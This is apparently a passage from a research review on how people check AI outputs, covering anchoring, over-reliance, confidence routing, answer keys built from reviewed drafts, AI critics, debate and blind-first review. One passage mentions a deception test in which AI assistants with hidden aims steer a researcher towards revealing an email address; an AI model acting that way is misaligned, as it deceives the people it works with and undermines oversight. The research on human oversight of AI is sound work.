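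These results make it hard to argue that people generally follow AI too closely. But the fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident. Someone can give the AI's answer too little weight and still miss its errors because they didn't look for the evidence that would expose them.

### What made the emissions checkers miss more?

Beck and colleagues tested the effort explanation directly in an experiment on emissions figures. They built on work by Lyberg and colleagues on why people make mistakes when checking survey codes. According to that work, checkers try to save mental effort, rely on shortcuts such as first impressions, and let their feelings about a source affect their judgement. Checkers also expect a suggestion to follow some logic, but the experiment did not test this.

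All 2,784 participants checked ten tables. The AI's figures for the first three tables were all right for some participants and all wrong for the others. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the rest only had to mark it. The researchers also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. They assigned all these conditions at random and scored only the last seven tables. Earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI, which the researchers presented as unrelated.

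| What differed between participants | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Having to supply the right value | Fewer corrections, more misses, fewer false corrections |
| First three AI figures wrong instead of right | No clear effect |
| Bonus for accuracy | No clear effect |
| More favourable attitude to AI | More misses, lower accuracy |

Having to supply the value makes "correct" the easier answer, so the effort explanation predicts the extra misses. However, the requirement did not make people less accurate overall. Accuracy was 68% with it and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for the participants' characteristics. People made fewer false corrections, which made up for the extra misses even though four of the seven figures were wrong. Most entries in an ordinary draft are right, which gives reviewers far more opportunities to make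 false corrections, so the same requirement might improve accuracy there.

The bonus may have failed because it was small and nine in ten participants could not win it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the task held them back. Participants caught only a low share of the rule errors, which fits this explanation, since someone who doesn't understand a rule won't find the error by trying harder.

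The result for the first three tables counts against the idea that first impressions last. It also fits poorly with the idea that reviewers trust an AI according to its record, because people who had just seen three wrong figures had good reason to become suspicious. However, they would have known this only if they had noticed the errors.

People with a less favourable view of AI changed more of the AI's figures, including more that were already right. This evidence is weaker, because nobody can assign attitudes at random and more than half of the participants had not taken the survey. Most of the AI's figures were wrong, so suspicion was likely to help. With a draft that was 95% right, the same suspicion might do more harm than good.

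### How long is it worth checking?

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the effort explanation using search theory, the mathematics of how long to keep looking for something that may not be there.

Suppose a draft has a probability *e* of containing one serious error. If the error is there, a reviewer who checks for *V* minutes finds it with probability

1 − exp(−*V*/κ),

where κ is the average time needed to find it. If κ is five minutes, five minutes of checking catch 63% of errors and ten minutes catch 86%. The miss rate is whatever remains, exp(−*V*/κ).

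Fixing an error takes *R* minutes, and an error that gets through costs someone *c* minutes later. In the first minute of checking, the chance of finding an error is about *e*/κ, and finding one saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is worth starting only if the expected saving is more than the minute it takes, which means

*e* > κ / (*c* − *R*).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the draft's error rate is higher than that, the reviewer should keep checking until the escape rate has fallen to 0.85%, which takes κ times the natural logarithm of *e* divided by the threshold. The numbers work out as follows:

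| Draft's error rate | Reviewer's belief about it | Minutes of checking | Miss rate | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 8.5% |

In this model, when a draft's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer spends eight fewer minutes checking it and misses the same number of errors. The share of the draft's errors that the reviewer misses therefore rises fivefold, even though the reviewer is making the best trade-off between time spent and errors missed.

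The last row shows the result for a reviewer who thinks the draft is ten times as reliable as it is. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time not spent on repairs, but loses about 46 minutes later to the extra errors, for a net loss of roughly 34 minutes. This is why Lijo describes over-trust as "faster and worse". Too little trust wastes less time, about seven minutes for a reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold.

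These predictions follow from Lijo's assumptions and are not findings about people. Lijo tested two of them, but on AI reviewers. The model assumes the reviewer cares about consequences that may fall on someone else, but a reviewer whose manager counts only the minutes spent reviewing has little reason to check at all. The model also assumes anyone who looks for long enough will find the error, and it leaves out false corrections.

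The emissions experiment only partly fits the model. Having to type in the right value raises *R*, which should lead to less checking and more misses, as it did. But a bonus for accuracy should also reduce misses by making errors more costly to the reviewer, and three wrong figures at the start should reduce them by raising the reviewer's estimate of *e*, yet neither had that effect.

Lijo also discusses an experiment with management consultants on a task that the AI handled badly. Consultants with the AI were faster than those without it but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Over-trust would explain this, but Lijo acknowledges that even consultants who knew the AI's true error rate might have checked very little if they thought a mistake in an experiment didn't matter.

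### Do people miss errors because they are rare?

Lijo's reviewer chooses to spend less time on better drafts and so misses more errors in them. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people who search for rare things, such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making the targets rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30 or 40%.

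Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people wanted more evidence before they reported a target. They found no consistent sign that people became worse at telling targets from other things. Wanting more evidence is sensible up to a point, because when few entries are wrong, one that looks slightly odd is probably right. The census verifiers, who missed many wrong codes but almost never changed a right one, fit this pattern.

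Rarity shifted people's answers more in experiments where they learned after every answer whether they were right. Reviewers of AI drafts seldom find out, so those experiments may exaggerate how much rarity affects reviewers. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests that some studies with weak results were never published.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and the majority verdict of seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely than not to miss a cell, a larger group makes a wrong majority more likely.

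Double keying would work better than a majority vote here, because only one person has to flag a cell to create a disagreement. If two students each independently missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, together they would flag about 74%. The true figure would be lower, since some cells are hard for everyone, and when the students disagreed, an arbitrator would still have to side with the one who saw the cancer.

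Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, asked online workers to decide whether a cloudy image contained a perfect T among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. A simulated AI drew a box around any shape it identified as a T, and its accuracy varied by group, from 50% to 95%. Sometimes it boxed a wrong shape in an image with no T. Participants could catch this error just by looking inside the box. Nearly all did when the AI was 50% accurate, but those with the 95% accurate AI caught significantly fewer of these errors.

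This is direct but limited evidence that people are more likely to overlook an AI's errors when those errors are rare. Each participant in the 95% group saw only two errors of this type. In a later experiment with AI accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, the trend for this type of error was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

Matzen and colleagues also asked participants to estimate how accurate the AI had been. Among those whose AI was right half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the images where it was wrong, compared with 85% for people who estimated correctly. Over-trust may have made the overestimators careless, as in Lijo's model. But the reverse could also be true, since people who overlook an AI's errors will naturally think it makes few.

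### Looking where the machine points

When the simulated AI failed to mark a T, participants were less likely to find it than people working without AI, who found about 74% of the Ts. A difference in skill is unlikely to explain this result, because everyone in the AI group had a qualification for consistently good work, while the unaided group were ordinary workers on the site.

Automated comments on code may affect programmers in the same way. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers completed 72 reviews of short programs in which the researchers had planted problems, from poor structure to bugs. For a third of the reviews, the developers had only the code. For another third, they also had a review written by GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or add to. For the rest, they had the code and a list of all the planted problems, which they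 believed an AI had written.

The developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 reported. Their reviews listed 11.8 problems on average, compared with 7.7 without GPT-4, but the extra ones were mostly minor. GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers' final reviews listed a median of 50%, the same as when they worked alone.

If the developers had searched as well as they did alone and added what they found to GPT-4's list, they would have caught half of the 58% of planted problems it missed, for a total of about 71%. The expected total is lower if GPT-4 mostly reported problems that people find easily, but Tufano and colleagues conclude that the developers found hardly any planted problems beyond those on its list.

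Reviews by people who worked alone also covered more distinct lines of code (484) than reviews that started from GPT-4's comments (371), which tended to stay on the lines GPT-4 had pointed to.

A simple wish to save effort doesn't explain this well, because the reviews took no less time with GPT-4's help, even for developers who had the complete list of problems. The developers seem to have spent much of that time reading and checking its comments.

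With only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Current models would also probably report more of the planted problems than GPT-4 did. A more complete list would help developers catch more problems, but it would not give them a reason to look at the lines it left out.

Evidence from working programmers is less direct. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 proposed code changes at a company that used automated comments. Developers acted on many of the comments, but changes took longer to close on average.

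### Does it matter who made the mistake?

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether the source of a suggested score matters, or only the number itself. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a suggested score of 5 out of 10, which they randomly attributed to a colleague or to an AI. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. In one version, four were right and the fair score was 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. In the other, one was right and the fair score was 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own scores.

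| Average distance from the fair score | Suggestion from a colleague | Suggestion from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Suggestion too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

For the harsh score, the gap was 22% larger with the AI label after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, region and experience. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by about 14%. For the lenient score, the difference was not statistically significant. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for the harsh score, but in an analysis of both versions together, the label had a significantly larger effect when the score was too harsh.

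Sensible trust is a poor explanation here, because teachers could see from the list that four of the five answers were correct, without relying on anyone else's judgment. Their scores were still far from the fair score, whichever label they saw. It is unclear how much of that gap the suggested 5 caused, since no group graded the work without a suggestion.

Goulas and colleagues think harshness made the AI seem competent and accountable, and that this explains over half of the effect. The evidence for this explanation is weak. Teachers answered the questions about the grader only after giving their own score, so some may have praised it to justify leaving its score unchanged. They also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague even when its score was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to its ability.

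Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers' "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, however, people with a low opinion of AI missed fewer of its errors. The two results need not conflict, because Beck and colleagues compared people with different attitudes, while the Greek experiment compared different labels shown to a group that was sceptical on average. But a reviewer's stated distrust of AI is not a reliable sign that they will correct its mistakes.

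The label may also matter less to people who use AI every day. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, with labels that randomly varied the author's seniority and whether the author had used AI. Nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves. The AI label had no detectable effect on their ratings, although some may not have noticed it. They rated the same code more highly when the label gave its author a senior job title.

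Most of the code contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues measured the engineers' opinions of the code and counted their comments, not the bugs they caught. Neither label changed the number of comments, so the higher ratings for senior authors' code don't necessarily mean that the engineers missed more bugs in it.

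## What happens when people grade AI outputs with AI help?

A second AI can help a person grade an AI's answer by offering a verdict, an explanation, evidence or a list of faults. Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of help on one fact-checking task, so their study gives some idea of which parts of an AI draft mislead people.

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth. The raters in the experiments were online workers without that training.

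The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini trained for the job. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the badly formatted results and took the majority verdict of the rest. Its confidence was the share of the remaining results that matched that verdict. If 24 of 33 usable results were "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 73% confidence.

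The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, while individual raters working without it were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and taking the majority raised the human figure to 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7%, which is still below the AI.)

### Sending people only the doubtful sentences

The AI was more accurate than people overall, but less accurate on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. Jain and colleagues therefore tried confidence routing, accepting the AI's answer when its confidence was high and sending the other cases to people. They set the threshold at 62%, which left 280 sentences for people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Replacing the AI's verdicts on them with the majority vote raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

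In a later round, raters also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. Their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. The percentages imply roughly these numbers of errors:

| | Errors in the 1,638 sentences people didn't judge | Errors in the other 280 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 125 | 111 |
| Routing, unaided raters | 125 | 80 |
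| Routing, raters with evidence | 125 | 43 |

With the best version of routing, about three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that no rater had judged, so better raters or better help could not have removed them. If the AI fact-checker accepted, with high confidence, one of the confident wrong answers that worry Shah and colleagues, routing would never send it to a human rater.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% limit using the same sentences they tested it on, so routing might help slightly less on new sentences. However, routing also beat the AI alone with a range of limits below 74%.

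The gain from evidence is less certain. The raters who saw it worked later than the unaided raters, and some had taken part in earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may partly explain why these raters did so well.

### Evidence, reasoning or verdict?

The cleaner test of AI help is a set of ten experiments run at the same time, each with its own raters, about 72 on average. One group got no help. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, from the search results alone to the full output with its confidence score. The last group saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. All the groups that got help also saw warnings that it might be misleading.

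The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 doubtful sentences in four of the ten experiments.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed outputs | no significant change | no significant change | 64.9% |

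(The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.)

Showing people the AI's reasoning together with its verdict raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. Given those effects, the display raises overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right only slightly more often than that on these sentences, so the overall gain was small and could have been chance. The same display would probably help people more on sentences where the AI is nearly always right, but on those the AI is more accurate on its own.

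Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only a verdict and a confidence score, meaning that they did worse than unaided when the AI was wrong. The scores on its wrong verdicts were all 62% or lower, so people evidently followed them despite the low scores. Wrong verdicts shown alone also seemed to lower accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. They were the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy over the whole set, but they did not significantly outperform most of the other kinds, including the AI's full output with its reasoning and verdict.

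Jain and colleagues also point out a weakness in how they measured over-reliance. They sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, not by whether the material shown to raters was right. Suppose the AI quotes a page that gives the correct date of a battle, but misreads it and reaches the wrong verdict. A rater who sees only the quotation has seen nothing false, yet a correct rating would count as evidence that the AI's mistake did no harm. The study therefore doesn't show that people can resist misleading quotations.

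Showing raters two opposed outputs didn't help them when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Raters may have ignored these outputs, since they contained twice as much text as the next longest kind of help. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

In a separate test, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from about 61% to 67%. But even with the bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did significantly worse on those sentences than people who didn't. This counts against the idea that people follow wrong verdicts only because they don't try hard enough. Every kind of help also made people take longer over each sentence.

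### Practice made the help less useful

When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided raters' accuracy over all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences, seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the full output with a confidence score now made raters less accurate on these sentences. They were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters.

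Routing still worked, reaching 90.3% with the majority vote of unaided raters and 90.5% when evidence was added. Beginners could apparently learn through practice much of what the AI's evidence had given them. The workers had done other fact-checking jobs in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much practice this took.

This fits the break-even rule, because people who make fewer errors on their own need a more accurate AI to benefit from its help. A company could test a review screen on new staff, find that it helps, and then train the staff until they would do better without it.

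### What if confidence doesn't pick out the errors?

Routing works only if the AI's confidence indicates where it is likely to be wrong and people do better than the AI on those items. Jain and colleagues' task happened to meet both conditions. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing on 1,886 items from nine existing tests, which covered knowledge, reading long texts, fact-checking and spotting deception. Jain also led this project, which used OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online workers.

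On the 952 items used to measure routing, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of raters was right 49.9% of the time. Routing, which chose between the two, was right 69.3% of the time, and its 0.4-point gain over the AI alone could easily be due to chance. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between them would have been right just under 78% of the time.

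On the three deception tests, the AI's confidence gave no indication of whether its answer was right. This is unfortunate because people had something to add on two of them. In one test, about AI assistants with hidden aims, people noticed an assistant steering a researcher towards revealing an email address, while the AI detected suspicious links disguised as learning material. For that test, choosing which cases to send to people by type of threat might work better than choosing by confidence, but this is based on a small number of examples.

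Xu and colleagues also tested a softer kind of draft on 122 items where the AI's confidence was low. Before giving their own answer, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| | Without help | With the AI's two likeliest answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's own answer wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The second gain was not statistically significant, and Xu and colleagues treat the difference between the rows as evidence of over-reliance. But when the AI was wrong, people on average did no worse with its help than without it, so this wasn't over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' sense. Xu and colleagues' closer reading of individual items does suggest some anchoring. People favoured the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. A wrong suggestion also sometimes led people away from an answer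 that most unaided raters had got right, especially on tedious questions.

A stronger AI would probably leave even fewer items that ordinary raters could improve on. Experts might do much better, particularly on the science questions, but Xu and colleagues did not test any experts.

### When reviewed drafts become the answer key

Developers often measure a model by comparing its answers with labels that people have approved. If those people approved or corrected the same model's draft, every error they missed counts as a correct answer. Under the simple assumption that reviewers who catch an error always fix it, the model's measured error rate is the share of its answers that they changed:

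measured error rate = *e*·(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)·*f*

If a model is wrong on 20% of items (*e*), and reviewers miss half of its errors (*m*) and wrongly change 1% of its correct answers (*f*), counting the answers they change gives an error rate of 10.8%, about half the true rate. Judging census coders by how many codes the verifiers changed is the same mistake.

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the problem using parsers, which are programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. For years, researchers had built answer keys for parsers by having people correct a parser's output, because this was faster than starting from scratch. For example, a parser might label "help" in "you need help" as a verb, and a reviewer would have to change it to a noun.

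Five trained students at MIT worked on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote a grammatical analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. A third reviewed the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth reviewed the output of one called RBG. The reviewers weren't told where the drafts came from. The three reviewed versions served as three answer keys, and each parser's score was the share of words whose grammatical role it got completely right according to the key.

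| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Student's draft, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's draft, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's draft, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the first key, but each scored higher than the other when the key was based on its own draft. Anyone who used such a key to choose between them would have picked the parser that drafted it. Each parser also scored higher against a key based on the other's draft than against the first key, because the two shared some errors.

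The review form was meant to prevent careless approval. Each line ended with a # sign that reviewers had to delete to accept the analysis, so they couldn't approve a word just by skipping it. They still accepted many of the parsers' choices.

The fifth student then judged the places where the keys differed, without knowing which was which, and preferred the version based on a student's draft in 57 to 64% of cases. This suggests that the parser-based keys were worse as well as biased. But the student-based key also came from a person reviewing a draft, so the comparison shows the harm of starting from a machine's draft instead of a student's and may miss any anchoring common to both.

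The harm came mostly from choices that only one parser had made. When a reviewer had approved one of these, the judge preferred the student-based version 74 to 85% of the time, compared with 52 to 58% when both parsers had made the same choice. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the words on which several parsers agree and analyse the rest from scratch.

Modern language models can affect an answer key even more strongly when the labels are a matter of interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations. The main experiment used excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three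 of them chose it.

Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text described as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The suggestions did not save time. Workers took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although workers who saw suggestions also had to say how helpful the suggestions were.

The workers' majority vote included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned when they saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87%, depending on the display, when they did. Accuracy scores for GPT-4 and Meta's Llama model were higher when measured against the labels of workers who had seen suggestions, although neither model had become any better at the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text.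 Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw Llama's suggestions.

The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about New Yorkers. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which moved data from the rarest personal motive to a tie for second most common.

These labels have no agreed right answer, so Schroeder and colleagues can't say how many of the changes were errors. With 20 labels to remember, some workers may have overlooked a label that fitted until GPT-4 suggested it. But a score of 0.79 would still be a misleading measure of how closely GPT-4 matches human judgement, because GPT-4 had influenced that judgement.

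Agreement between workers doesn't protect against anchoring either. All five workers agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels when they saw no suggestions, and on 38% when the form highlighted those labels. Much of that agreement may come from a single source, as on Zooniverse, where several volunteers could accept one person's transcription. People who label a test set should therefore not see the answers of the model being tested.

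### Does a critique anchor less than a verdict?

An AI can list what is wrong with an answer and leave the grade to a person. OpenAI's early work on this, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), found that people reported more flaws in answers when they could use a model's critiques, without taking much longer. Reports of minor flaws increased the most, but reports of serious flaws increased too. People also gave the answers lower ratings, which weren't necessarily more accurate.

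Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came from the model's critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. They used about as many of the model's critiques as unaided people wrote in total, so they must have written fewer of their own. They would presumably have found some of the model's points anyway. Like the developers who started from GPT-4's code reviews, they reported more flaws with help but may have searched less themselves.

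OpenAI later trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that such critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But the critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a person into a mistake they would not have made alone.

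People working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer invented bugs. They apparently helped by removing false points rather than by finding bugs the critic had missed. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024), people who used CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time, a modest advantage over the roughly 50% expected if the two groups were equally good.

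An AI critique can also anchor a numerical grade. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have brought the ratings together, but with one set of four ratings, chance could have produced the same pattern. The 2026 paper lists excessive anchoring as an open design problem.

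People can also write the critique themselves. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which experts criticise AI-drafted descriptions of video clips and a model then rewrites them. Fully describing even a five-second clip can take a person more than ten minutes. Cen and colleagues report that the critique system was faster and more accurate than having people edit the descriptions directly.

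Part of the improvement may come from the experts looking closely at the clip before they see a draft. They first label details that are easy to overlook, such as camera shake or a change of focus, and the model writes its description from those labels. This makes the process partly a form of blind-first review.

None of these experiments gave critiques to one group and verdicts on the same answers to another, so they provide no direct evidence that critiques anchor reviewers less. But a reviewer can check a critique's points one at a time, which should make it easier to reject the false ones. For example, a programmer can run the code to see whether a reported bug is real, but wouldn't know where to look if given only the verdict "incorrect".

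Being able to check an AI's critique doesn't help reviewers with the problems it leaves out. If the AI lists three small faults in an answer and overlooks a serious one, the reviewer may accept all three and still give the wrong grade. When reviewers can check a critique, its errors probably anchor them less than a verdict's would, but it may draw their attention away from everything else just as much.

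### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides between them. This is meant to give each AI a reason to point out what the other omits. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers usually compare it with a single AI arguing for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

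*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than a single advocate when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. These debaters could quote passages that the judge would otherwise never see, so it isn't clear how far the result applies when everyone has the same evidence.

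More recent experiments have been more favourable. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19. Their accuracy in judging claims about the disease rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after an AI debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single AI advocate. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose more after hearing the single advocate than after a debate.

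Carro and colleagues ran a larger series of experiments with 507 people and ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported early research. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

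Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Part of that rise may be chance, since people who guessed both times would have drifted back towards 50%. But two more groups also read a debate and then discussed it, and their accuracy rose from about 52% to 63% and from about 50% to 54%, although neither gain was statistically significant alone. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%.

With a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that means little. That group had only about 80 people, so the experiment can't firmly establish that debate is better.

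The comparison also favours debate because it differs from ordinary review. Carro and colleagues had the single advocate argue for each of the two statements in turn, so its side was right only half the time. An AI used to draft answers would normally be right more often. If it were right 95% of the time, people who accepted every answer would do better than the 59% they reached after a debate. Debate would be more useful where nobody knows how often the AI is right, or where it might have a reason to mislead.

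Jain and colleagues' raters gained nothing from reading two opposed arguments, but they had less room to improve than Carro and colleagues' judges. The raters could search the web and were already right about two-thirds of the time, while most of the judges started near chance. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the arguments were also short and the debaters could answer each other.

It is unclear how much AI companies use AI-assisted grading in their own work. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was beginning to build critics like CriticGPT into how people rate its models' answers. More than two years later, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight methods in production.

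## Which review procedures reduce anchoring, and what do they cost?

In blind-first review, the reviewer records an answer before seeing the draft, then reads the draft and decides whether to change that answer. The draft can't affect the first answer, so the record always includes one independent human judgement, even if the reviewer later abandons it.

Showing people the relevant information before the anchor can reduce anchoring, even when they don't record anything. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes an experiment in which 312 online participants saw an anchoring number either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. On average, estimates were 51% of the way from the anchoring number to the true value when people saw the number first, and 68% of the way when they saw it afterwards.

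### Who answers first?

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested blind-first review on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. The AI gave every finding a confidence score, and a red triangle marked any that scored 60% or more.

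The triangle influenced radiologists more when they saw it from the start. They marked 20% of findings that scored just below 60% and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 percentage points. In the blind-first group, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%. The effect was mostly limited to findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

Blind-first review did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. The blind-first group was right on 90% of findings, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, the blind-first group did four points better when the AI was wrong and two points worse when it was right. If those differences are real, blind-first review would improve accuracy on these findings only when the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. But with so few radiologists, these small differences could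 be chance.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found a similar trade-off in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often workers chose the right ingredient to replace.

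| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three obstacles together recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. They barely changed overall performance, which implies that people also used correct suggestions less. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three, so a short wait may work about as well as recording an answer.

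Reviewers sometimes abandon a correct first answer after seeing the AI's draft. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, a fictitious AI gave a rating that contradicted the evidence. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the AI's rating, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards.

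But when the blind-first group then saw the AI's rating, only 43% gave the right final answer. Ten of the 74 adopted the AI's rating, so the other 32 who answered wrongly must have chosen "medium", halfway between the AI's rating and the one the evidence supported. In a second experiment, 260 people saw clearer evidence and judged three cases where the AI was wrong. When they had to confirm or modify its ratings, about 30% of each group got all three right.

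The design of the screens may explain why Agudo and colleagues' participants changed so many answers while the radiologists changed so few. The radiologists' own diagnoses stood unless they changed them, and they changed only 70 out of 10,560. Agudo and colleagues' participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, so their last decision was about the AI's answer, not their own. The radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, which may have mattered as much. Still, a blind-first procedure should probably keep the reviewer's answer as the default.

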